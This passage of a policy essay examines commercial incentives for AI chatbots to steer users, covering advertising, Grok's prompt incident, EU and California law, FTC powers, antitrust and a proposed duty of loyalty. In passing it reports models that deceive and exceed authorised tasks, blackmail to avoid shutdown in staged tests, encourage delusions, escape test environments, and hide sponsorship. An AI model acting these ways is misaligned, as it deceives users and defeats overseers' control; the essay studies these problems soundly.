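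In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or for results such as purchases. OpenAI therefore has some reason to want conversations to lead towards shopping, even if no advertiser influences an answer. There is no evidence that it has trained ChatGPT to steer them that way. In March, the company reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

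### Anthropic's pledge and whether it sells

In February 2026, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would stay free of ads. The pledge rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertiser-influenced answers, and product placements that users haven't asked for. In Anthropic's example of someone who can't sleep, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something.

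Anthropic objects to ads even when they are separate from the answers, because they give a company an incentive to keep people in the chat. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once revenue targets depend on it. OpenAI's first eight months of advertising are consistent with that prediction, but a new product that sells well would normally expand anyway.

Outsiders can easily check the pledge, at least for visible ads, but it isn't permanent. Anthropic says it will be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the decision. It also plans to let Claude handle purchases for users who ask. In the pledge, Anthropic says that users, not advertisers, should initiate these transactions, but it doesn't say whether it could take a commission on them.

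Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes how Anthropic marketed its decision to keep ads out of Claude just before the Super Bowl, with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026), but this comparison doesn't establish that restraint increased Anthropic's revenue.

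But the figures don't support that conclusion. Anthropic gained ground mainly among programmers and business customers, who had no need to switch to Claude to avoid ads because OpenAI's business plans have none either. Among ordinary consumers, ChatGPT kept growing after the ads arrived, from just over 1 billion weekly users in August to 1.2 billion in October. Its market share did fall below half in June, when Gemini's app had no ads, but nobody has shown that advertising was the reason.

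The pledge has also cost Anthropic little so far. ChatGPT's ads bring in about $1 billion a year at their current rate, which is only 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue of about $40 billion and less than $1 for each weekly user. Anthropic has far fewer consumers to show ads to, so it has probably given up much less. That could change, since ChatGPT's annualised ad revenue grew tenfold in five months, from only $100 million around the start of April. The pledge will be hardest to keep if Anthropic's subscription revenue disappoints while its rivals earn large sums from ads.

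#### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Anthropic's largest rivals have not made the same promise. Google had already tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, when a job advertisement revealed plans for ads in the Gemini app. Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build ads that use clues from several messages to work out what a user might buy. After journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism asked about the post, Google gave it a vaguer title but left the duties unchanged, according to Dergarabedian (2026) in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*.

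Dergarabedian attributes the plan to falling revenue from traditional search and the rising cost of running AI. OpenAI's success may also have played a part, but Google has relied on advertising revenue for two decades and had little need for a rival's example. Google could still change its mind, since a job listing does not commit it to a launch.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. This keeps ads out of the conversation, but Meta still has a reason to encourage people to reveal what they want. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, which is much closer to steering users. Microsoft's Copilot had ads before ChatGPT did. Anthropic is therefore the exception, and it is also one of the companies with the least to gain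 from consumer advertising.

### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, Grok added remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated conversations. The remarks had no obvious commercial purpose and were more likely to embarrass xAI than to win it customers. Musk, xAI's owner, had made similar claims in public, so many people suspected that his politics had influenced Grok's remarks.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, telling it to give a particular answer on a political subject. The change broke the company's internal policies, and whoever made it had got around the usual review. xAI did not name the person. It reversed the change and promised stricter checks on edits to the prompt, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of Grok's system prompts.

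Users noticed the remarks within hours, and their complaints led xAI to publish Grok's system prompt, a real concession because most companies keep theirs private. Outsiders can check a published prompt for political instructions, though they still have to trust that it is the one in use. Despite the new checks, Grok praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025 after another change to its instructions.

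A rule that one employee can bypass at night is weak regardless of competitive pressure. Finke and Casper found a subtler bias towards xAI in the company's models, but it caused no comparable outcry.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company missed several monthly sales targets earlier that year while Anthropic gained ground. Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be.

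OpenAI shelved the model anyway. Reuters reported on September 28 that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, confirmed this. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

The decision fits a promise OpenAI made in May 2025, after the flattery episode, to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. Sixteen months later, OpenAI stopped a flagship product because of its own test results while a rival was ahead. Among these cases, this is the best evidence that a company can follow its own standard when doing so hurts it competitively.

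It is less certain that OpenAI would delay a model that was merely too persuasive. A model that deceives its operators and exceeds its instructions endangers the businesses that pay for it, and OpenAI had just been through a serious security incident. Selling such a model could have cost OpenAI more than delaying it. A highly persuasive model might please both advertisers and users, as HH pleased the people who tried it. The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

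### Where banned propagandists go

Companies enforce their rules most visibly against covert influence operations. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that had broken its usage policies, including propagandists, scammers and hackers. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that had run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media. The service used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should like, share or reply to a real person's post. Anthropic banned the operators and found that none of the content had gone viral.

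Whether such bans reduce propaganda depends on what the operators do next. Once a provider closes an account, it can no longer see what the customer does. The best evidence that operators switch to other models comes from outside the AI companies. In 2024, the security firm Recorded Future linked CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news sites, to OpenAI's models. In 2025, the firm concluded that CopyCop was very likely running its own modified versions of Meta's open Llama 3 models instead.

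That is close to a documented case of displacement, though it doesn't prove that a ban caused the move. The operators may have wanted lower costs, fewer refusals or more privacy. Some operations don't need to move, because they already use several companies' products. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian operation that had used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

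Bans still interrupt a campaign, force its operators to rebuild, and lead to reports that help social media companies find the fake accounts. But they do much less to stop operators who can switch to an open model.

### How far to trust the cases

These cases became public because something went wrong, somebody leaked, or a company wanted credit. If OpenAI or Google quietly rejected a profitable but manipulative feature last year, it probably didn't make the news. The public record may also omit cases in which an AI steered users and nobody noticed. So counting the known successes and failures would give a poor estimate of how often companies restrain themselves.

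The GPT-4o decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers felt that HH was "slightly off", which now seems like a clear warning, but testers may have had similar doubts about some of OpenAI's several earlier updates to the model that turned out fine. Without a record of any such doubts, it is hard to say how unreasonable it was for OpenAI to trust the trials.

Much of the evidence about motives also comes from insiders. Four employees told the New York Times about HH's effect on daily return visits, and most of the people who described internal arguments did so anonymously. Some may have lost those arguments, which could affect how they remember them. OpenAI was facing lawsuits, which gave it a reason to present the episode as a technical mistake. The insiders and OpenAI agree that testers had doubts and that favourable user trials outweighed them, so that part is fairly secure.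 Their accounts are much less useful for judging whether OpenAI would have decided differently if Google had been further behind.

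## What the law requires and how companies responded

A company that refuses to steer its users has to worry that a rival will take the money it turns down. A law can remove that worry because it binds the rival too. In the earlier example of companies A and B, steering earned a company 3 more than restraint if its rival held back, and 1 more if its rival steered. If a regulator discovers one case of steering in ten and fines the company 40, steering costs 4 on average, which is more than it gains in either case. Both companies then do best by holding back, and each earns 10 instead of 7.

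The law has to be specific and enforced for this to work. If the wording is so vague that courts would punish only half of the cases regulators discover, the average penalty falls to 2, and a company again earns more by steering when its rival holds back. The law also has to apply to both companies. If it applies only to B, B holds back and earns 6 while A steers and earns 13.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

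The EU's AI Act deals with persuasion in two places. Article 5 bans certain manipulative AI systems, whoever makes them. Other articles require the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

The ban has applied since February 2025. An AI system breaks it only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
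2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to promote books and hide its intent might meet the first three conditions. It would fail the fourth, because buying an unwanted book does not cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, significant harm includes serious damage to people's finances, even when it builds up over time, so a chatbot that steered someone into bad insurance for years might qualify. Also under the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

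A second ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, several models sent customers in financial trouble to payday lenders. A business in Europe whose assistant did this would run a far greater legal risk than a bookshop whose chatbot used pressure to sell books.

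A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, which has revenue of about $40 billion a year, 7% would be about $2.8 billion. A fine that large is a serious deterrent, but the bans' harm condition excludes much of the everyday commercial steering that experiments have found most effective.

### The Code of Practice for the most capable models

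The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are meeting these duties. Companies that stay out of the Code are still bound by the duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

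While experts were drafting the Code, people disagreed about whether it should focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the result as a compromise. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the only one whose definition mentions fundamental rights.

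The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people do or believe, aimed at a large part of the public or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It can involve persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and the definition gives particular weight to influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition doesn't require a political aim, so it could arguably cover a provider that secretly steered tens of millions of shoppers. The provider could reply that the Code concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and that favouring one airline over another requires no advanced capability.

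For each of the four risks, signatories commit to:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be;
- define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached;
- keep the model off the market, or restrict it, while the risk is unacceptable;
- monitor the model after release, and give independent evaluators free access to it, in some cases including a version with minimal safeguards;
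- send the EU's AI Office their unredacted framework and a report on each model, including its system prompt.

A signatory may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but the European Commission does not allow this for the four named risks. A signatory therefore can't avoid setting tiers for manipulation by arguing that manipulation is hard to measure.

Because developers must hand over the system prompt, a regulator can check it for a hidden instruction to favour a sponsor. An outside auditor would have to infer that instruction from thousands of answers. But this part of the Code covers the developer's model, not the prompt a retailer writes when it builds a shopping assistant on that model.

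#### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers manipulation. TechInformed reports that no Chinese company was among the signatories and that Meta rejected the entire Code, saying it set Europe "down the wrong path". Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that companies that refuse to sign give up the legal certainty that signatories have.

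#### What the Commission can do

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the annualized revenue from ChatGPT's advertisements as of August. If a provider could earn $1 billion a year by secretly steering users, a single fine of that size would deter it only if it thought the chance of being caught and paying the maximum was above 83%. Losing access to European customers would be a much bigger threat.

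Enforcement also takes skilled staff. When the chairs of the group that drafted the chapter finished their work in July 2025, they recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. The Commission may also have other priorities at first. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

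### What companies wrote to comply

In May 2026, a year after dropping persuasion from its voluntary framework, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as a risk in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI says it designed this document to meet the baseline requirements of the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI. The table compares the framework's treatment of manipulation with the Code's requirements.

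| What signatories commit to | What OpenAI published on manipulation |
|---|---|
| An estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm | No estimate yet, though OpenAI makes one for each of the other three risks |
| Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | No tiers, and a description of the approach as "exploratory" |
| State-of-the-art tests | A stated preference for monitoring after release over tests before it |
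| Monitoring after release | Monitoring after release |

The same document has three tiers for cyberattacks and three for biological and chemical weapons, with examples. For manipulation, OpenAI seems to have met only the last of the four commitments in the table. It may have told the AI Office more, because the Code requires companies to publish only a summary of their framework. But OpenAI describes its whole approach as early-stage, so it probably has no detailed set of unpublished tiers.

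OpenAI also describes the risk more narrowly than the Code does. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, all of which outsiders might carry out with its models. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs a network of fake accounts, but it is a poor safeguard against steering by OpenAI itself, since the company would have to report its own conduct.

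When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it described the framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control by AI systems. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) also listed harmful manipulation and described a tiered system for evaluating models against the listed risks. This is closer to what the Code requires than OpenAI's approach is, although Anthropic doesn't explain in its summary how persuasive a model must be to reach a given tier. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy still don't cover manipulation.

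Anthropic's published tests mostly concern misuse by customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 has sections on political even-handedness, election integrity and automated influence campaigns, but none devoted to how far the model can change people's minds. In its election tests, Anthropic gave models 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600. This shows that the model refuses to write election misinformation on request, but Anthropic did not test there whether the model could sway a voter who asked for advice, or whether it favours its maker.

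METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template to help companies write such frameworks. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), last revised that November, is written for a hypothetical developer. For cyberattacks, it proposes a tier for models that succeed half the time on problems that would take a typical expert eight hours. For manipulation, it states that developers should define a measurable tier but leaves the definition blank.

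The template's proposed safeguards are more useful. They include publishing the system prompt and avoiding any training or prompting that would make a model "surreptitiously influence user opinions". A rule like that would restrain the provider itself, and a company could adopt it without first working out how to measure persuasion.

#### How much the law changed

The law clearly changed what OpenAI wrote. In 2026 the company listed manipulation in the document it produced for regulators, while its voluntary framework still left persuasion out. The Code may also have influenced Google DeepMind, which added its manipulation threshold two months after the Code came out. That makes the threshold weaker evidence of what a company will do without legal pressure.

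Companies have shown much less sign of changing what they build or sell. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that it delayed or altered a model because of its persuasive ability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven independent experts graded nine companies, found that developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it also found that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. Mistral had signed the whole Code but still received the lowest score of the nine, along with advice to publish a full framework.

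The experts collected their evidence by early June 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone, so companies then risked little by keeping their tiers vague. If OpenAI's entry on manipulation still has no tiers after the Commission reviews it, that will be better evidence of how seriously regulators take this part of the Code.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

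Anthropic supported the law partly because that last duty prevents companies from quietly abandoning their commitments "as competition intensifies". Companies can still abandon them openly if they explain why.

A company that doesn't follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much about every 13 minutes. The publicity from a case brought by California's attorney general would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

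SB 53 hardly reaches persuasion, because of how it defines catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
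- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Theft here includes theft by false pretences. A model that independently defrauded people of more than $1 billion in one incident could therefore qualify, but a chatbot that persuaded millions of voters or shoppers wouldn't.

OpenAI uses one document for both California and the EU. Because that document is its official framework under SB 53, California might argue that OpenAI must also follow the passages on manipulation, though they promise so little that they would be hard to break.

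The law also gives companies a reason to separate their legal commitments from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a compliance framework, which they can be penalized for departing from, and a separate voluntary policy. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise to pause training from its voluntary policy.

### Consumer protection law

Older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices may restrain commercial steering more than the new AI laws do, because the older laws also apply to harm that falls short of a catastrophe. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

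The FTC's authority over deceptive practices can turn a voluntary promise into an enforceable one. OpenAI tells users that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If it secretly sold favourable answers to advertisers, the FTC could treat the broken promise as deception. The same would apply to Anthropic if it put paid product placements into Claude after promising users that it wouldn't. A drawback is that a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less. But hiding a payment can be deceptive even if the company has promised nothing. So can a chatbot's false answer when a user asks whether it is advertising, as happened in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

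The FTC can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive. The practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The earlier example, a chatbot that costs each of 500 million users $20 a year, could easily qualify, although it falls far short of the severe harm that OpenAI's voluntary framework covers.

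In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation shows that the FTC is willing to apply its general powers to AI developers, though none of this indicates that it suspects either company of steering its users. An earlier FTC inquiry, which began in September 2025, was more relevant to persuasion. It asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how their companion chatbots affect children and how they make money from users' engagement.

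The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban. It normally has to obtain an order first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. A company might therefore profit from steering until the FTC catches it, although states can also bring cases under their own laws. A federal AI law could block those cases by overriding state law. In its 2026 proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic argues that Congress should leave claims under state law intact.

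### Rules on advertising and companion chatbots

Some rules restrict steering more directly, by requiring businesses to disclose it. EU consumer law requires businesses that show search results to make clear which companies paid for a higher ranking. If a user asks a shopping assistant for a flight and it recommends a sponsored one without saying so, that looks much like a search engine hiding a paid ranking, though courts may have to decide whether a conversation counts as a search. The FTC likewise expects advertisements to be recognisable as advertisements, whatever their format.

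These rules would make it risky to hide sponsorship, which most of the models in the audit by Wu and colleagues tended to do. The rules would do less to limit labeled persuasion, since "Sponsored" labels made little difference in the book experiment.

A California law in effect since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A chatbot that discloses that it is AI complies with the law, even if it hides who is paying for it.

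Another California law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Companies must make clear that the companion is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier draft would have restricted how companies use unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part. The final law addresses some dangers of attachment but does not stop companies from encouraging it.

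### Objections to regulating persuasion

Vagueness is a problem for any law against manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A company can't reliably comply with a law if it can't tell what the law prohibits, and it may stop its chatbot from giving useful advice just to be safe. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by regulating payment and secrecy. A court can determine whether an airline paid for a recommendation without having to define manipulation. Such a rule would also need to cover the provider's own interests, since a provider can steer users for its own benefit without any payment.

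OpenAI's main objection to thresholds is that tests before release predict harm poorly. METR's template contains a similar warning that a model's test scores have no clear relationship to the damage it could do in the real world. Persuasive ability can be measured, however. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) evaluated ten newly released models for persuasion and manipulation, and *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) includes manipulation among the risks it tests from outside the companies. A tier could start at, for example, an average opinion shift of 15 points after a ten-minute conversation. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ calculations. Reaching the tier could trigger closer examination instead of a ban, so a badly chosen number would do less harm.

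Free speech is a stronger objection, especially in the US. The First Amendment protects political argument most strongly, so a law that stopped chatbots from persuading people about taxes or candidates would probably fail in court. Advertising has less protection, and misleading advertising has none. Courts have also often upheld requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. They have not settled how far a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In a 2025 case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a companion chatbot's words as speech at that early stage of the case. For now, American law can restrict commercial steering more than other kinds of persuasion. This fits the experimental evidence fairly well, since hidden steering has had much larger effects on purchases than on political views.

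The EU may be unable in practice to enforce the AI Act against some providers. The Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, including Meta and the Chinese developers that didn't sign the Code, and the Commission can restrict a company that ignores it. But no regulator can recall an open model that people have already downloaded, and fines are unlikely to deter covert propagandists.

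This objection has less force against rules on how a provider treats its own users. If a Chinese rival ignores the law, the law still protects ChatGPT's users in Europe from being steered by OpenAI. They lose that protection only if they switch to the rival, for instance because it has used its commissions to offer a better free product. The European Commission would then have to act against the rival quickly, before companies that obey the law lose so many customers that they demand a weaker law.

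## Agreements, shared testing and duties of loyalty

Passing and enforcing a law takes years, and companies could act sooner by agreeing among themselves to hold back. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

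Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter concerns the speed of AI research and doesn't mention persuasion. It is still evidence that people inside these companies doubt one company can restrain itself for long, although the claim also gives their employers an excuse not to slow down. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the US can't pause because China won't. This common objection to slowing down has less force against a limit on steering. If American companies refused secret commissions, they would have a little less money for research, but no Chinese company would gain a better model.

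### Agreements among companies

An agreement directly addresses the advantage a rival gets from steering. In the example of companies A and B, a binding agreement would raise each company's earnings from 7 to 10, provided each could check that the other was complying.

Promises about persuasion are hard to check, because a company can change a system prompt in minutes and a rival can't see how much weight it gives to users' approval in training. By contrast, outsiders might notice if a company paused a large training run, because thousands of chips would sit idle. Promises not to sell favourable answers are also easier to check, because a company that sells them has to tell the buyers. If OpenAI offered them to even a small share of its 100,000 advertisers, somebody would probably talk, though a private deal with a single hotel chain could stay secret for much longer.

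#### Whether competition law allows it

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies that fix prices face the same kind of payoff table as A and B, since each earns more if neither undercuts the other. Unlike price fixing, which harms customers, an agreement not to steer them would benefit them, but US courts are wary of defenses based on such benefits. In a 1978 case, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

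An agreement to keep all advertising out of chatbots would therefore be risky, because it would take away something advertisers want to buy and might raise subscription prices. An agreement on how to test for manipulation, or how to label a paid recommendation, looks much more like ordinary standard-setting.

In September 2026, a dispute over slowing AI development reached the courts. Amodei wrote in an essay that some safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for an exemption, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, a Norwegian news report.

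On September 18, four consumers sued those three companies and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, not internal documents, and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The lawsuit doesn't prove there was an agreement, but it may discourage companies from making conditional promises. If a company announces that it will keep ads out of its chatbot as long as its rivals do, a plaintiff could call that an offer. An unconditional pledge like Anthropic's is legally safer, but rivals can exploit it.

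The companies are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", or an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

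AI companies may not need an antitrust exemption for modest agreements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Two chatbot companies could ask for such a letter about a shared labelling rule. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition.

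The US agencies currently offer no general guidance on collaboration between competitors. They have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to replace them, as a Mercatus Center submission explains.

#### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's Chinese summary of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments. Guidance on commitments could matter for persuasion, because someone has to decide what keeping a promise about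 manipulation involves, but nothing in the reported plan deals with persuasion specifically.

The companies take FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, as their model. But US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body can't stop a member from leaving when a rule becomes expensive. It also can't bind companies that never join. 李 reports that the first round of assessments will probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

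### When rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mainly on whether they followed the right instructions, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, invented facts or schemed.

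Anthropic looked for flattery in long conversations between simulated users and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It found some in every model it studied except OpenAI's o3. In the worst cases, a model at first questioned a user's delusion and suggested getting help, but began to encourage it after several more messages, so a test with only one question and answer would have missed the problem. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 were among the models that behaved this way.

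The exercise only partly covered manipulation. Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail someone in a staged scenario to avoid being shut down, and all of them sometimes did. Neither company measured how much the other's models could change people's opinions, or whether those models would favour a sponsor.

Rivals make good testers because they have the skill and a reason to look hard, but they may go easy on each other if each expects to be tested in return. They also depend on each other's goodwill for access. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken its terms of service. The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange, so the results don't cover the models people use now.

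### Watching for changes

A continuing audit would put the same questions to a chatbot every week and look for changes in the answers. It would improve detection and, unlike an agreement, would not require rivals to cooperate. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, both companies hold back once the chance of getting caught exceeds 30%.

Most published audits of steering have been one-off studies, though FAR.AI has repeated its test on newer models. Regular testing costs money, and a company can close accounts it suspects belong to testers. Auditors would have more power if the law required companies to give them access. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly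 reporting serious incidents.

Auditors could learn more if companies published their system prompts. xAI has published Grok's since the South Africa episode, and Anthropic publishes prompts for its Claude apps. A complete and accurate prompt would clearly show an instruction to favour a sponsor, but it would not show steering trained into the model. Most businesses that build shopping assistants on these models don't publish their own prompts.

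Researchers could learn even more from records of real conversations, because these include people whose habits a chatbot has stored for years. The companies mostly analyse these records themselves. Anthropic found that few Claude users asked how to vote, for example, but outsiders can't repeat the count. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as one of those services. Users could donate their chat histories, although volunteers may not be typical.

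### A duty of loyalty

Detection would matter less if providers had no reason to steer. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford issue brief, propose a legal duty of loyalty for companies that build or run AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as booking a trip as well as answering questions. The duty resembles a lawyer's obligation to put a client's interests first. It has at least four parts:

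1. The company discloses referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
2. It doesn't steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. It uses the data from a task only for that task, unless the user gives informed consent to other uses.
4. It gets the user's explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

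The second part goes further than existing disclosure rules. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent may never see the options it rejected. In the book experiment, "Sponsored" labels made little difference, which supports their view.

The duty would fall on the companies because software can't own assets or pay damages. Existing law probably doesn't impose it automatically, so Congress or a regulator would have to act. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, from June 2026, would create an FTC registry of agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting their provider to the user's detriment. The bill was still a discussion draft when the Stanford brief came out in August.

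A legal duty would remove both the provider's motive to steer users and the advantage a rival gains by steering them, but only with strong enforcement. Suppose a company makes 3 from steering, courts discover one case in ten, and the only penalty is to hand back the 3. The company still keeps 2.7 on average. Genasci Smith and colleagues don't expect users' lawsuits to solve this, because the harm is invisible and each person's loss is usually small. They would also require companies to report serious incidents, such as unauthorised actions and financial damage, to the FTC.

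The proposal is deliberately limited to agents that act for a user, and would start in fields such as healthcare and finance. It might not cover a chatbot that persuades someone to choose a particular novel but leaves them to buy it themselves. Yet the experiments found the largest effects of steering in shopping advice. Courts would also have to decide when a slightly worse recommendation "materially" undermines a user's interests.

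### Agents that the user controls

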